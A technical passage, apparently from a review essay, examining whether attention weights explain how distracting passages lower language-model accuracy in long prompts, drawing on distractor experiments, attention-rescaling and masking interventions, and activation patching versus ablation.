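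Much of that gap arises because the older method requires matching words. Gema and colleagues also ranked the heads by attention to the relevant sentence compared with the rest, ignoring what the heads added to the logit. Disabling 50 of those heads reduced the overlap to 0.148. This attention-only ranking did about as well as their main ranking in two of the six models, and it did better in Gemma-3-27B, where the overlap after disabling 20 heads was 0.118 against 0.369. So attention can be quite a good way to find heads that matter, but it is not reliable across models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the 2019 question in generative models in another way. They increased attention to words such as "the" and "of", which did not reliably improve predictions.

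The most direct answer to the dispute comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They define influence by removal: a piece of the prompt influenced an answer if taking it out makes that answer much less likely. Averaging attention over all heads often predicts this badly. In one of their examples Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, reports the length of a field goal from a match report. One head attends strongly to the three distances in the report, and two others attend to seemingly unrelated text. The method therefore gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a passage s by

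score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (attention of head h to s)

To set the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random parts of many training prompts, measure how the probability of the original answer changes, and fit θ to predict those changes. They can then score a new prompt without deleting anything. They report that the scores are about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every prompt, and that using the scores to prune unimportant context improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents.

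This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about influence, contrary to the bluntest reading of Jain and Wallace. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to calibrate the weights against deletions to make that information usable. Their coefficients are averages over many prompts, and each θₕ gives a unit of attention from its head the same value in every prompt. No coefficient on the single head in the bridge example can distinguish the two versions, because their attention maps are identical, although the maps of other heads might distinguish them in a full model.

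## An account of distraction built on attention shares

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention to score the passages in one prompt at a time. Attention might also explain why accuracy across many prompts falls as the amount of distracting text increases. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang argue that, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, hard distractors take attention away from the gold passage and that, because of the softmax, the first few cause most of the drop in accuracy.

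### Replacing unrelated text with hard distractors

Gao and colleagues used questions from the Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA datasets. Each prompt contained the gold passage and enough distractors to reach a fixed length, in random order. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after GPT-4o-mini had filtered out any that contained the answer. The other distractors were unrelated context, either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. Gao and colleagues raised the proportion of hard distractors from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the length constant.

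They summarise each result by the percentage of the total loss of accuracy that occurs in the first tenth of this range. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with repeated filler and 128,000 tokens, they report 58 percent. Their own table of accuracies gives 63 percent, since accuracy falls from 68.0 to 45.5 percent when a tenth of the distractors are hard and to 32.5 percent when all of them are. The same table gives 58 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the text probably attaches the figure to the wrong model. These are the percentages that follow from the published accuracies at that length, with repeated filler:

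| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 77 | 60 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 68 | 79 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 82 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50 | 32 | 22 | 67 |

The 102 means that Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better when all the distractors were hard than when a tenth were. Every figure is well above 10, but the effect is weaker in the largest model, which also lost less accuracy overall. Each accuracy was measured on 200 questions, so its standard error is up to 3.5 points, which makes the percentages unreliable where the total loss is small.

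"The first tenth" is also a lot of text in a long prompt. The passages are 100 to 150 tokens long, so a 128,000-token prompt holds about a thousand, and a tenth of those is about a hundred hard distractors. Zhu and colleagues used only twenty documents in total. In 4,000-token prompts, a tenth is about three passages, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 89.0 percent without them and 89.5 percent with them.

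Unrelated text can also lower accuracy. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0 percent of the Natural Questions correctly when the prompt contained repeated filler, but only 44.5 percent when it contained random Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA the figures were 81.0 and 42.5. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 87.0 to 82.5 on Natural Questions and from 96.0 to 93.5 on TriviaQA. An engineer who suspects the passage about bread ovens may therefore be right, depending on the model, though the effect of a thousand unrelated passages may not carry over to one.

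### The gold passage's share of attention

The explanation starts from the softmax. A token with attention score s contributes eˢ to the total by which the softmax divides. Suppose that in some head every token of the gold passage has the score s, every hard-distractor token has a score lower by Δₕ, and every token of unrelated text has a score lower by Δᵤ. Let the gold passage have G tokens and the distractors D tokens, of which a proportion p are hard. The factor eˢ cancels, which leaves

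gold share = G / (G + D[(1 − p)e^(−Δᵤ) + p e^(−Δₕ)])

This ignores the question and the instructions, which add a constant to the denominator. If all passages have the same length, D/G is simply the number of distractors, N, and

gold share = 1 / (1 + N[(1 − p)e^(−Δᵤ) + p e^(−Δₕ)])

In an example with 100 distractors, the gap is 8 for unrelated text and 2 for hard distractors. If the gold passage contributes 1 to the denominator, each unrelated passage adds e^(−8), or 0.0003, and each hard distractor adds e^(−2), or 0.135, which is about 400 times as much.

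| Hard distractors | Denominator | Gold passage's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 of 100 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| 100 of 100 | 14.53 | 0.07 |

The first ten hard distractors account for 61 percent of the total fall in the share. Each additional one adds the same amount to the denominator, so it lowers the share less as the denominator grows. Gao and colleagues prove that the share always falls and flattens out as p rises if hard distractors score higher than the unrelated text.

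Their published formula has 1 where the first formula above has G, the gold passage's length, which is correct only if the gold passage is one token long. They justify this by noting that the gold passage is short compared with the distractors. That would be a reason to ignore G in the denominator, but not to replace it with 1 in the numerator. The mistake makes the share much too low. With a thousand unrelated passages of 128 tokens each and the gaps from the example, the correct share is 0.75, but the published formula gives 0.02.

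The argument doesn't depend on the height of the curve. Under both formulas, a hard-distractor token outweighs an unrelated one by a factor of e^(Δᵤ − Δₕ), and the curve falls steeply and then flattens. When a tenth of those thousand passages are hard, the share has completed 92 percent of its total fall under the correct formula and 98 percent under the published one.

### The measured gaps

The account requires hard distractors to score much closer to the gold passage than unrelated text does. Gao and colleagues checked this in a small set of heads. Using 50 prompts, they chose the heads with the highest average attention score, before the softmax, from the question's tokens to the gold passage's tokens. They used scores because at 128,000 tokens the attention weights became too small for the computer to represent accurately. On the other 150 prompts, they measured how far each kind of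 text scored below the gold passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was about 7 to 10 for the repeated filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors. The two gaps differed by 5.83 on average, so by their calculation each hard-distractor token receives as much attention as about 340 filler tokens.

Ranking heads by their scores is an odd way to find the ones that attend to the gold passage, because adding 5 to every score in a head would move it up the ranking without changing its attention weights. The softmax depends only on differences between scores. The large gaps do show that the selected heads favour the gold passage over filler. The ranking was also very stable between the two groups of prompts, with a correlation of 0.96 for the top 16 heads. But stability doesn't show that the answer depends on these heads, and choosing heads by attention can give a different set from choosing them by contribution.

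The figure of 340 is also rough because Gao and colleagues average the scores over each passage's tokens, whereas the softmax adds up their exponentials. A passage with one token at 8 and another at 0 has the same average score as a passage with two tokens at 4, but it gets 27 times as much attention. A single matching name in a distractor could therefore attract far more attention than you would expect from the passage's average score.

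The formula also assumes that the gaps are constant, but the difference between them shrank from 8.0 when 1 percent of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90 percent were. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, because hard distractors have their greatest advantage when there are few of them. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the formula doesn't explain the change.

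### From attention to accuracy

The experiment is strong evidence that hard distractors cause errors, because Gao and colleagues changed the passages while holding the length constant and shuffled the order to avoid favouring any position. In their lay summary of *The First Drop of Ink*, they also explain the steep early loss of accuracy by saying that "distracting documents strongly compete for the model's focus". They didn't test this explanation by changing the gold passage's share of attention while keeping the passages the same. Their evidence for it is that the curves for attention share and accuracy both fall steeply at first and then flatten.

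The resemblance is still some evidence for the account. The formula implies a less pronounced early loss in short prompts, because a tenth of 30 passages adds little to the denominator. With the gaps from the example, 36 percent of the fall in the gold share comes in the first tenth when there are 30 distractors, against 92 percent when there are a thousand. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions roughly follows this pattern, with no early loss at 4,000 tokens and 58 percent at 128,000.

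However, a process unrelated to the gold passage's share could produce the same curve. Suppose each hard distractor has a 1 percent chance of containing a wrong answer convincing enough to mislead the model on a vulnerable question. A hundred hard distractors would then mislead it on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, of those questions, and a thousand would mislead it on nearly all of them. The 1 percent figure is invented and happens to fit Qwen2.5-7B well, but any process in which one bad passage is enough to mislead the model gives a curve of this kind.

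Even if the effect works through attention, the gold passage's share may not be what matters. In the bridge example, the passage about the railway bridge takes attention from the gold passage and also pushes the margin towards 1890. Because attention weights sum to 1, these two effects grow together. In the example with 100 distractors, the hard ones get 0.57 of the attention when there are ten of them and 0.93 when there are a hundred, so their share rises as steeply as the gold passage's share falls. We therefore can't tell from the curve whether the model got too little information from the gold passage or too much from the hard distractors.

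#### Attention and errors in the same prompts

The account also needs a link between a low gold share and a wrong answer in the same prompt. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found this link in retrieval heads, but they don't report it for their own prompts. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention and errors together in 126,473 trials on five small models. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to this statement in a short prompt. Liu then recorded these heads' attention to the statement and how far the log-probability of the correct code fell from its value in the short prompt.

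The logarithm of the attention share explained between 35 and 58 percent of the variance in this loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained between 2 and 8 percent. So attention on the right statement is a useful predictor of failure, and a much better one than prompt length.

The relationship was nonlinear in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. A model with the same threshold would lose almost nothing from the first ten hard distractors in the example above, because the gold passage would still have a share of 0.42. Accuracy therefore may not fall steeply at first even when the attention share does.

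Liu describes this evidence as "predictive, not causal". Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 in prompts with no such statement and 0.25 to 0.52 in prompts with at least one. Such a statement both takes attention from the original and supplies a rival answer, so attention would correlate with error whichever of the two mattered. Among prompts without a rival code, where the losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance.

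Liu's rival statements are also a harsher test than ordinary hard distractors, because when a prompt gives two codes for the river in the same words, even a perfect reader has to guess. Splitting probability evenly between the two codes would lower the correct code's log-probability by 0.69. With one rival in a prompt of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's log-probability fell by 1.37, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the drop.

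### Sharpening attention

If a low gold share causes the errors, raising that share should reduce them. Gao and colleagues tried to raise it by lowering the softmax *temperature* τ, which divides every attention score before the exponential. Models normally run with τ = 1. A lower value widens the gaps between scores and so increases the share of the highest-scoring token. At τ = 0.9, the gaps of 8 and 2 become 8.9 and 2.2, and the gold share with ten hard distractors out of 100 rises from 0.42 to 0.48.

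They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions at this temperature, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They reply that the model was trained at a temperature of 1 and that changing it afterwards disrupts what the model has learned.

This reply is reasonable. They describe a general change to the attention computation, so it presumably sharpened attention in every head, including heads with other functions. Changing early layers also changes the residual streams that later heads read, so the gold passage's share in the retrieval heads may not have risen as the formula implies. So the result doesn't refute the account, but it doesn't support it either. The only experiment that tried to alter attention while leaving the passages in place had the opposite result from the one the account predicts.

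Gao and colleagues conclude that simple interventions at inference time can't reduce the effect. One temperature setting in one model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since Zhu and colleagues changed accuracy by altering attention in selected heads.

### Filtering out passages

Filtering normally removes distractors and shortens the prompt at the same time. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80 percent hard distractors and 20 percent random Wikipedia passages, and removed hard distractors about 20,000 tokens at a time. In the second, they reversed the proportions and removed random passages.

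| Prompt length | Hard share when removing hard distractors | Hard share when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both experiments until the prompt was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors worked better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none remained in one of the prompts. Gao and colleagues also shortened prompts while holding the proportion of hard distractors at 20, 50 or 80 percent, and the three curves largely overlapped. They conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shortening the prompt, unless the filter removes nearly every hard distractor.

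This result matters to anyone building a RAG system, because an improvement after filtering doesn't show that the removed passages were the distracting ones. It is also a problem for the attention account. When Gao and colleagues removed random passages, the number of hard distractors stayed at roughly 210. With a gap of 2 for hard distractors and 8 for random passages, the 210 hard distractors add 28.4 to the denominator, and the 840 random passages add only 0.3. Removing nearly all the random passages leaves the gold share at 0.034, so the formula predicts almost no improvement. Removing hard distractors until the context was 47,000 tokens long should have raised the share about fivefold, from 0.009 to 0.043. Yet accuracy rose about equally in both cases.

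Random Wikipedia passages may have a smaller gap than the repeated filler used for the measurements, which would make the account fit slightly better. With a gap of 4 instead of 8, removing the passages raises the share from 0.022 to 0.034. That is still far less than the fivefold increase from removing hard distractors. The difference at 27,000 tokens is much easier to explain, because the formula gives a share of 0.51 with 3 percent hard distractors and 0.034 with 97 percent. Competition for attention could explain why the last stage of filtering helps so much, but the earlier gains seem to need a different explanation.

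#### Does length do damage by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also fell when they used attention masking to hide all the irrelevant tokens, so that none could compete with the relevant text for attention.

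Liu reproduced the masking result on MMLU but disputes what it means. Masked tokens still count towards the positions of later tokens, which leaves a long gap in the numbering that did not occur in training. In the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time when neutral filler was visible and 48 to 54 percent when the same filler was masked. Masking itself lowered accuracy there, so a loss under masking doesn't isolate the harm caused by length.

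But Liu's result doesn't rule out that length lowers accuracy on other tasks. Finding a code is easier than solving an exam question, and on MMLU, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 percent. Gao and colleagues report a similar difference between tasks when there were no hard distractors. As repeated filler lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 89.0 to 87.0 percent on Natural Questions, but from 86.5 to 70.0 percent on HotpotQA, where it had to combine facts.

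## Experiments that change where the model attends

The temperature test by Gao and colleagues changed every attention score in the same way. Zhu and colleagues raised attention only to the gold passage, in 20 of a model's 672 heads, and accuracy rose from 59 to 92 percent. The prompts stayed the same, so the change in attention must have caused the change in the answers. It is less clear what this shows about the original errors.

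### Raising attention to the gold passage

Zhu and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by their average attention to the gold passage and called the top-ranked ones *contextual heads*. On average, the top head attended more to the gold passage than to the most-attended other document when the model answered correctly, and less when it answered wrongly. The next four heads showed the same pattern.

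They then changed the weights with a rescaling formula known as split-softmax. Suppose that a head gives the gold passage a total weight of π while the model produces one token of its response. The formula replaces π with π^τ and multiplies every weight outside the passage by

(1 − π^τ) / (1 − π)

so that the weights still sum to 1. Because π is less than 1, a τ below 1 raises the passage's share and a τ above 1 lowers it. These are the effects on a share of 0.106, the leading head's average in the wrong cases:

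| τ | Gold passage's new share | Factor for all other weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 1000 | 0 | 1.12 |

The strongest increase is drastic, equivalent to adding 3.5 to the attention score of every token in the gold passage before the softmax. At the other extreme, τ = 1000 is effectively attention masking.

The accuracies are for half of the dataset's 2,654 questions, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches one on the list.

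| Documents in the prompt | Change to the top 20 heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage and 19 others | None | 0.59 |
| Gold passage and 19 others | More attention to the gold passage (τ = 0.1) | 0.916 |
| Gold passage and 19 others | Less attention to the gold passage | 0.320 |
| Gold passage only | None | 0.847 |
| 19 others only | None | 0.276 |

The decrease is the more informative result. Removing the gold passage from the prompt lowers accuracy by 31 points, and reducing attention to it in 3 percent of the heads lowers accuracy by 27. So most of the passage's benefit depends on these heads attending to it while the model writes its answer.

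Zhu and colleagues also raised attention to the gold passage in randomly chosen heads, using τ = 0.3. With fewer than 20 heads, accuracy improved by less than 0.3 percent, and with 50 it fell. This is a useful control because the formula raises small shares the most. A head that gave the gold passage 0.01 of its attention would give it 0.25 after the change, so attention in the random heads shifted a great deal while the answers hardly changed. However, Zhu and colleagues report this control only for τ = 0.3, and the accuracy of 0.916 required τ = 0.1.

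Accuracy peaked at 20 contextual heads and then declined. With τ = 0.1 in 600 heads, it fell below the original 0.59. Most heads presumably have other functions, and making them all attend to one passage interferes with those functions.

### Why a repair does not identify the cause

Zhu and colleagues conclude that too little attention from these heads to the relevant text "is the cause of LLM distraction". Their experiment supports the weaker claim that more attention to the right passage is enough to correct most of the errors.

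Applying the formula required knowing which passage contained the answer, and an intervention that points the model to the answer is likely to help whatever the original problem was. Adding the 19 other documents lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, and the intervention then raised it by 32.6. The model therefore did better with all twenty documents and altered attention than with the gold passage alone, so at least 6.9 percent of the questions must be ones it got wrong without any distractors and right after the intervention.

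Part of the gain may also come from how answers are graded. Zhu and colleagues mention that some of the other documents may contain a reasonable answer, which an exact-match test would count as wrong if it isn't on the list of accepted answers. Steering the model to the labelled passage also steers it to the answer that the test accepts.

The bridge example shows why a successful repair is weak evidence of what caused the error. The railway bridge passage causes the error in the first version of the example, and the bread ovens passage causes it in the second. Applying the formula with τ = 0.3 raises the gold passage's weight from 0.1 to 0.50 in both. The margin falls from 0.27 to −1.63 in the first version and from 0.22 to −1.66 in the second, so the model answers "1964" each time. The same repair works equally well on two errors with different causes, and it would also work if neither passage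 were to blame and the wrong year came from the model's training.

The formula also increases attention to the gold passage and reduces attention to every other document at the same time, so the improvement could come from either change. At τ = 0.1, a gold share of 0.106 rises to 0.80, and every other document loses more than three quarters of its weight. A more specific test would move attention from one suspect passage to the attention sink and leave the gold passage's weight unchanged. If the answer then changed from "1890" to "1964", that would be good evidence that direct reading of the suspect passage had sustained the error.

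### Focus directions

The gold passage isn't labelled outside an experiment, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a change that would work without the label. For each head, they learned two vectors called focus directions, d_Q and d_K. They multiply both by a strength α, then add d_Q to the head's queries and d_K to its keys. The vectors were trained to maximise attention to the gold passage, using prompts that contained no other documents.

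With α = 0.3 in 20 heads, accuracy on the twenty-document questions rose from 59.4 to 67.1 percent, closing about 30 percent of the gap to the accuracy with the gold passage alone. Raising α to 1 reduced accuracy to 45.8 percent.

At α = 0.4, where accuracy was 67.0 percent, the fifth-ranked head's attention to the gold passage rose from 0.185 to 0.445. The extra attention came mostly from the sink, which fell from 0.294 to 0.016. The head's total attention to the 19 other documents also rose, from 0.339 to 0.453. In all five leading heads, the wrong document with the most attention received more than before.

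So the model made fewer errors while attending more to the most distracting wrong document. This counts against the view that heavy attention to a passage is the problem, and fits better with the view that these heads had been taking in too little of the gold passage. But the directions change several things at once, including what later heads receive, so the result doesn't establish which view is right.

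Some algebra suggests how the directions work. The new score for position j, before dividing by √d, is

(q + αd_Q)·(kⱼ + αd_K) = q·kⱼ + αd_Q·kⱼ + α(q + αd_Q)·d_K

The last term is the same at every position, so the softmax cancels it and, as the formula stands, the vector added to the keys has no effect. (It could favour some distances over others if the model encodes position in the keys after this step.) The remaining change is αd_Q·kⱼ, a bonus for tokens whose keys point in a certain direction. The documents come before the question, so their keys contain no information about it, and the bonus can't pick out the relevant document by itself. The head must do that through q·kⱼ, the match between question and document that it computes anyway. The directions seem to move these heads' attention from the sink to the documents, where the heads' existing preferences determine which tokens receive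 it. Training would encourage this, since the training prompts had no distractors to take attention from.

The benefit doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried the directions on several long-prompt tasks, including four RAG datasets. With 32,000-token prompts, the same Llama model's average RAG score fell from 63.0 to 62.1 when they used the directions in 10 heads and to 60.3 when they used them in 20. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average rose from 57.7 to 58.8 with 10 heads.

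They report that either adding or subtracting the directions improved 34 of 48 task categories (71 percent). But they tried four settings for each category, and if the settings differed from the baseline only by noise, at least one would still beat it in about 80 percent of categories.

### Moving attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya also changed where the model attends, and found little or no benefit. They tested the idea that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) gather information from nearby text and make it available later in the text. If so, attending more to these words should help. They added a constant δ, between 0.1 and 2, to the attention score of every function word in all heads and layers.

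| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.8 points better at a distance of 15 tokens, 1.5 worse at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

With δ = 2, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 percent. The paper concludes from this that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it reflects the model's processing without controlling it.

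There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that their largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, that they tested two of the four models with only two seeds, and that their texts were Wikipedia extracts of at most 512 tokens. They also acknowledge that they checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B looks especially doubtful because the greatest harm occurred at δ = 0.1, which increases a function word's term in the softmax by just 11 percent.

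Even the measured 24 percent increase is puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its term in the softmax by 7.4. If function words had a tenth of a head's attention, this would raise their share from 0.1 to 0.45, a far larger increase. Either these words already had most of the attention, or the measurement includes other words too. The second seems plausible because the starting values of 0.0113 and 0.0112 nearly match the averages Dangal and Shakya report for *all* tokens five positions back.

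The outcome measure isn't clear either. They report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", and their formula for degradation measures how quickly attention declines with distance. If the same measure applies here, the experiment shows that one change in attention didn't produce another, but not whether the model's predictions changed.

A separate test in the same paper does measure retrieval. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. We would expect LLaMA-3.2-1B to do worse if attention mattered, because its attention falls more steeply with distance, but Dangal and Shakya say that attention would predict the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both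 models did better as the distance grew and average attention fell, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

They also suggest that the null result occurs because function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. This is partly right, but information in one position's hidden state can reach another position only through attention. It is more useful to distinguish a weight αⱼ from the content Wxⱼ that it multiplies. If a word's content is irrelevant to the answer, we shouldn't expect doubling its weight to change the answer.

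Zhu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Dangal and Shakya's. One experiment moved attention to a passage containing the answer, in 20 heads chosen because they attend to such passages, while the other moved it to words like "the" and "of" in every head. Together with the random-head control, they suggest that attention affects the answer when the right heads attend to useful content, and often makes no difference otherwise. The function-word experiment can't show that attention to a passage is harmless, because it never moved attention to or from a passage.

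### Which layers, and which positions

These interventions don't show at which layers a distractor harms the model's accuracy. To find out, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, masked distractors a few layers at a time. They gave Gemma-2-9B prompts that mention, for example, a fishing rod and then a bank, and asked whether the bank is a geographical feature or a financial institution. They also inserted random Wikipedia sentences, which made the model much less accurate.

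They then prevented all the other tokens from attending to the inserted sentences, in blocks of five layers. This improved accuracy in early layers but made no difference from about halfway through the model. Masking the sentence about the fishing rod lowered accuracy, and that effect also disappeared about halfway through. By then, the model's final choice between "yes" and "no" had become detectable in the residual stream at the last position. Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-13B and in a smaller Gemma model.

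They attribute the errors to timing. Information from "fishing rod" has to reach "bank" before information from "bank" reaches the question. Distractors delay the first step, and if the second happens too early, the question gets the wrong meaning. To test this, they copied the vector for "bank" from a prompt without distractors into the same prompt with them, and accuracy rose. The measured gain is inflated because they counted a success if the copy worked at any of the layers they tried. But inserting random noise instead helped far less, even with many more attempts per question.

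An attention map of the last few layers would show none of this. If the bridge question follows the same pattern, a head near the end could put 70 percent of its attention on the bread ovens after earlier layers had already determined the answer, "1890".

An attention map can also show the right layers but the wrong position. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added five irrelevant images to each prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without these distractors, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both with and without them. They then masked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers.

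| Connections masked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to the answer position | 3% | 2% |
| From distractor images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| From distractor images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| From all earlier content to images | 10% | 57% |

The answer position attended very little to the distractors directly. More than 90 percent of its attention went to text, and the five extra images raised its average attention to images only from 3.6 to 5.1 percent. Their content reached the answer largely through the words of the question, which had attended to the images in the middle layers. An engineer who looked only at attention from the answer position would probably conclude that the extra images were harmless. Kukreja and colleagues found that masking unrelated text had almost no effect, but they masked it only at the final position.

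Like the rescaling experiment, this one relies on labels, which here mark the images to ignore. To check whether the masks helped only by telling the model where to look, Huynh and colleagues also named the relevant image in the prompt. Distractors had lowered the model's accuracy by 13.1 points, averaged over different orderings of the answer options, and naming the image recovered only 2.3 of them, so the masks did more than direct the model to the right image. They also targeted the suspected cause of the errors, which makes the result better evidence about that cause than a boost to the gold passage would be. It still isn't a pure test of the distractors' content, because masking them leaves more attention for the relevant image.

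Masking attention to relevant text can also have large effects. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models a passage followed by a multiple-choice question, and stopped the answer options from attending to the passage. Average accuracy dropped from 69.3 to 42.5 percent, although the position that produced the answer could still attend directly to the passage. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that attention only describes what a model does.

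The full drop of 27 points probably overstates the importance of that route. When Ok and Lee put the passage after the options, the options couldn't attend to it either, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Accuracy in that arrangement was 54.5 percent, about the same as with no passage. The masked models did 12 points worse, so some of the damage must come from the masking itself, which puts a model into a state it never encountered in training.

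## When ablation and patching give different answers

Activation patching and ablation can disagree about the same component even when both work as intended, because they test different claims.

### One layer and two prompts

Ablation and patching gave very different results in a small experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. The first prompt lists a man's four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then counts off three of them, ending "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1". The next word should be "Mango". The second prompt is the same except that it ends "1 Peach 1 Mango 1 Grape and 1", so the next word should be "Orange". By convention, the first prompt is called *clean* and the second *corrupted*, although the corrupted prompt here makes sense and has its own right answer.

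The experimenter measured the logit margin of "Mango" over "Orange". One intervention zeroed the output of every attention head in layer 12, on each prompt separately. Another copied that layer's attention output from the clean run into the corrupted run.

| Run | Margin of "Mango" over "Orange" |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 9.35 |
| Clean prompt, layer 12 attention removed | 8.66 |
| Corrupted prompt | −10.72 |
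| Corrupted prompt, layer 12 attention removed | 0.08 |
| Corrupted prompt, clean layer 12 attention patched in | 5.32 |

The second and last margins come from converting percentages back into logits. Removing the layer's attention left 92.6 percent of the margin on the clean prompt and almost none on the corrupted one. The experimenter concluded that the layer is redundant under normal conditions but is the only route still carrying the correct signal under corruption.

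The second half of that conclusion doesn't fit the numbers. If every other route carried the corrupted prompt's answer, "Orange", removing layer 12 would have left the margin well below zero. The layer's attention seems to matter a lot for answering "Orange" and very little for answering "Mango". This may be because the clean prompt counts the fruits in their original order, so the model can answer by copying the word that followed "Grape and" in the list. This shortcut gives "Mango" on both prompts, but is right only on the clean one. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it used only one pair of prompts.

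### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for an answer on a given prompt if replacing its output changes the answer. It is *sufficient*, relative to another prompt, if inserting its output into that prompt's run produces the answer. Ablation in the clean run tests necessity, and patching from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. On the clean prompt, layer 12's attention was sufficient for "Mango" but not necessary.

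Ablation and patching should give different answers when heads are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the right answer, patching either one into a corrupted run restores the answer, but ablating either one in the clean run has no effect. The results are reversed if the model needs both heads, because ablating either one destroys the answer and patching in only one fails to restore it. A researcher who uses only ablation will therefore systematically miss redundant heads, while one who only patches single heads will miss those that work only together.

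For a distracted model, the clean prompt might be the bridge question without the railway passage, and the corrupted prompt might be the same question with it. Patching a head's clean output into the distracted run tests whether restoring that head alone is enough to correct the answer. Ablating the head in the distracted run tests whether the error depends on it, but also removes any support the head was still giving to 1964. Ablating it in the clean run tests whether the model needs the head when nothing distracts it, which isn't evidence about the error.

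Patching both removes the old value and inserts a new one. In the fruit experiment, patching moved the corrupted margin by 16.0 logits, and removal alone moved it by 10.8. If both interventions covered the same token positions, removing the corrupted output accounted for about two thirds of the patch's effect, and the clean output's content accounted for the other third.

### Measuring recovery

Researchers usually report patching results as a fraction of the gap between the two runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the formula

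recovery = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the clean margin. In the first bridge example, the margin of 1890 over 1964 is 0.27 with the railway passage and −0.41 without it. If a patch brings it to −0.07, the recovery is (−0.07 − 0.27) / (−0.41 − 0.27), or 50 percent.

The answer changes to 1964 once recovery passes 40 percent in this example, but the answer in the fruit example doesn't change until recovery passes 53 percent. The same percentage can therefore mean a corrected answer for one pair of prompts and an uncorrected one for another. Recovery can also exceed 100 percent, and the formula becomes unstable when the two runs have similar margins, because the denominator is then close to zero.

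High recovery doesn't show that a component performs the task. In the fruit experiment, patching the first layer's feed-forward block gave 99.5 percent recovery. The patch probably restored the identity of the one fruit that differed, and the rest of the model then solved the clean problem as usual.

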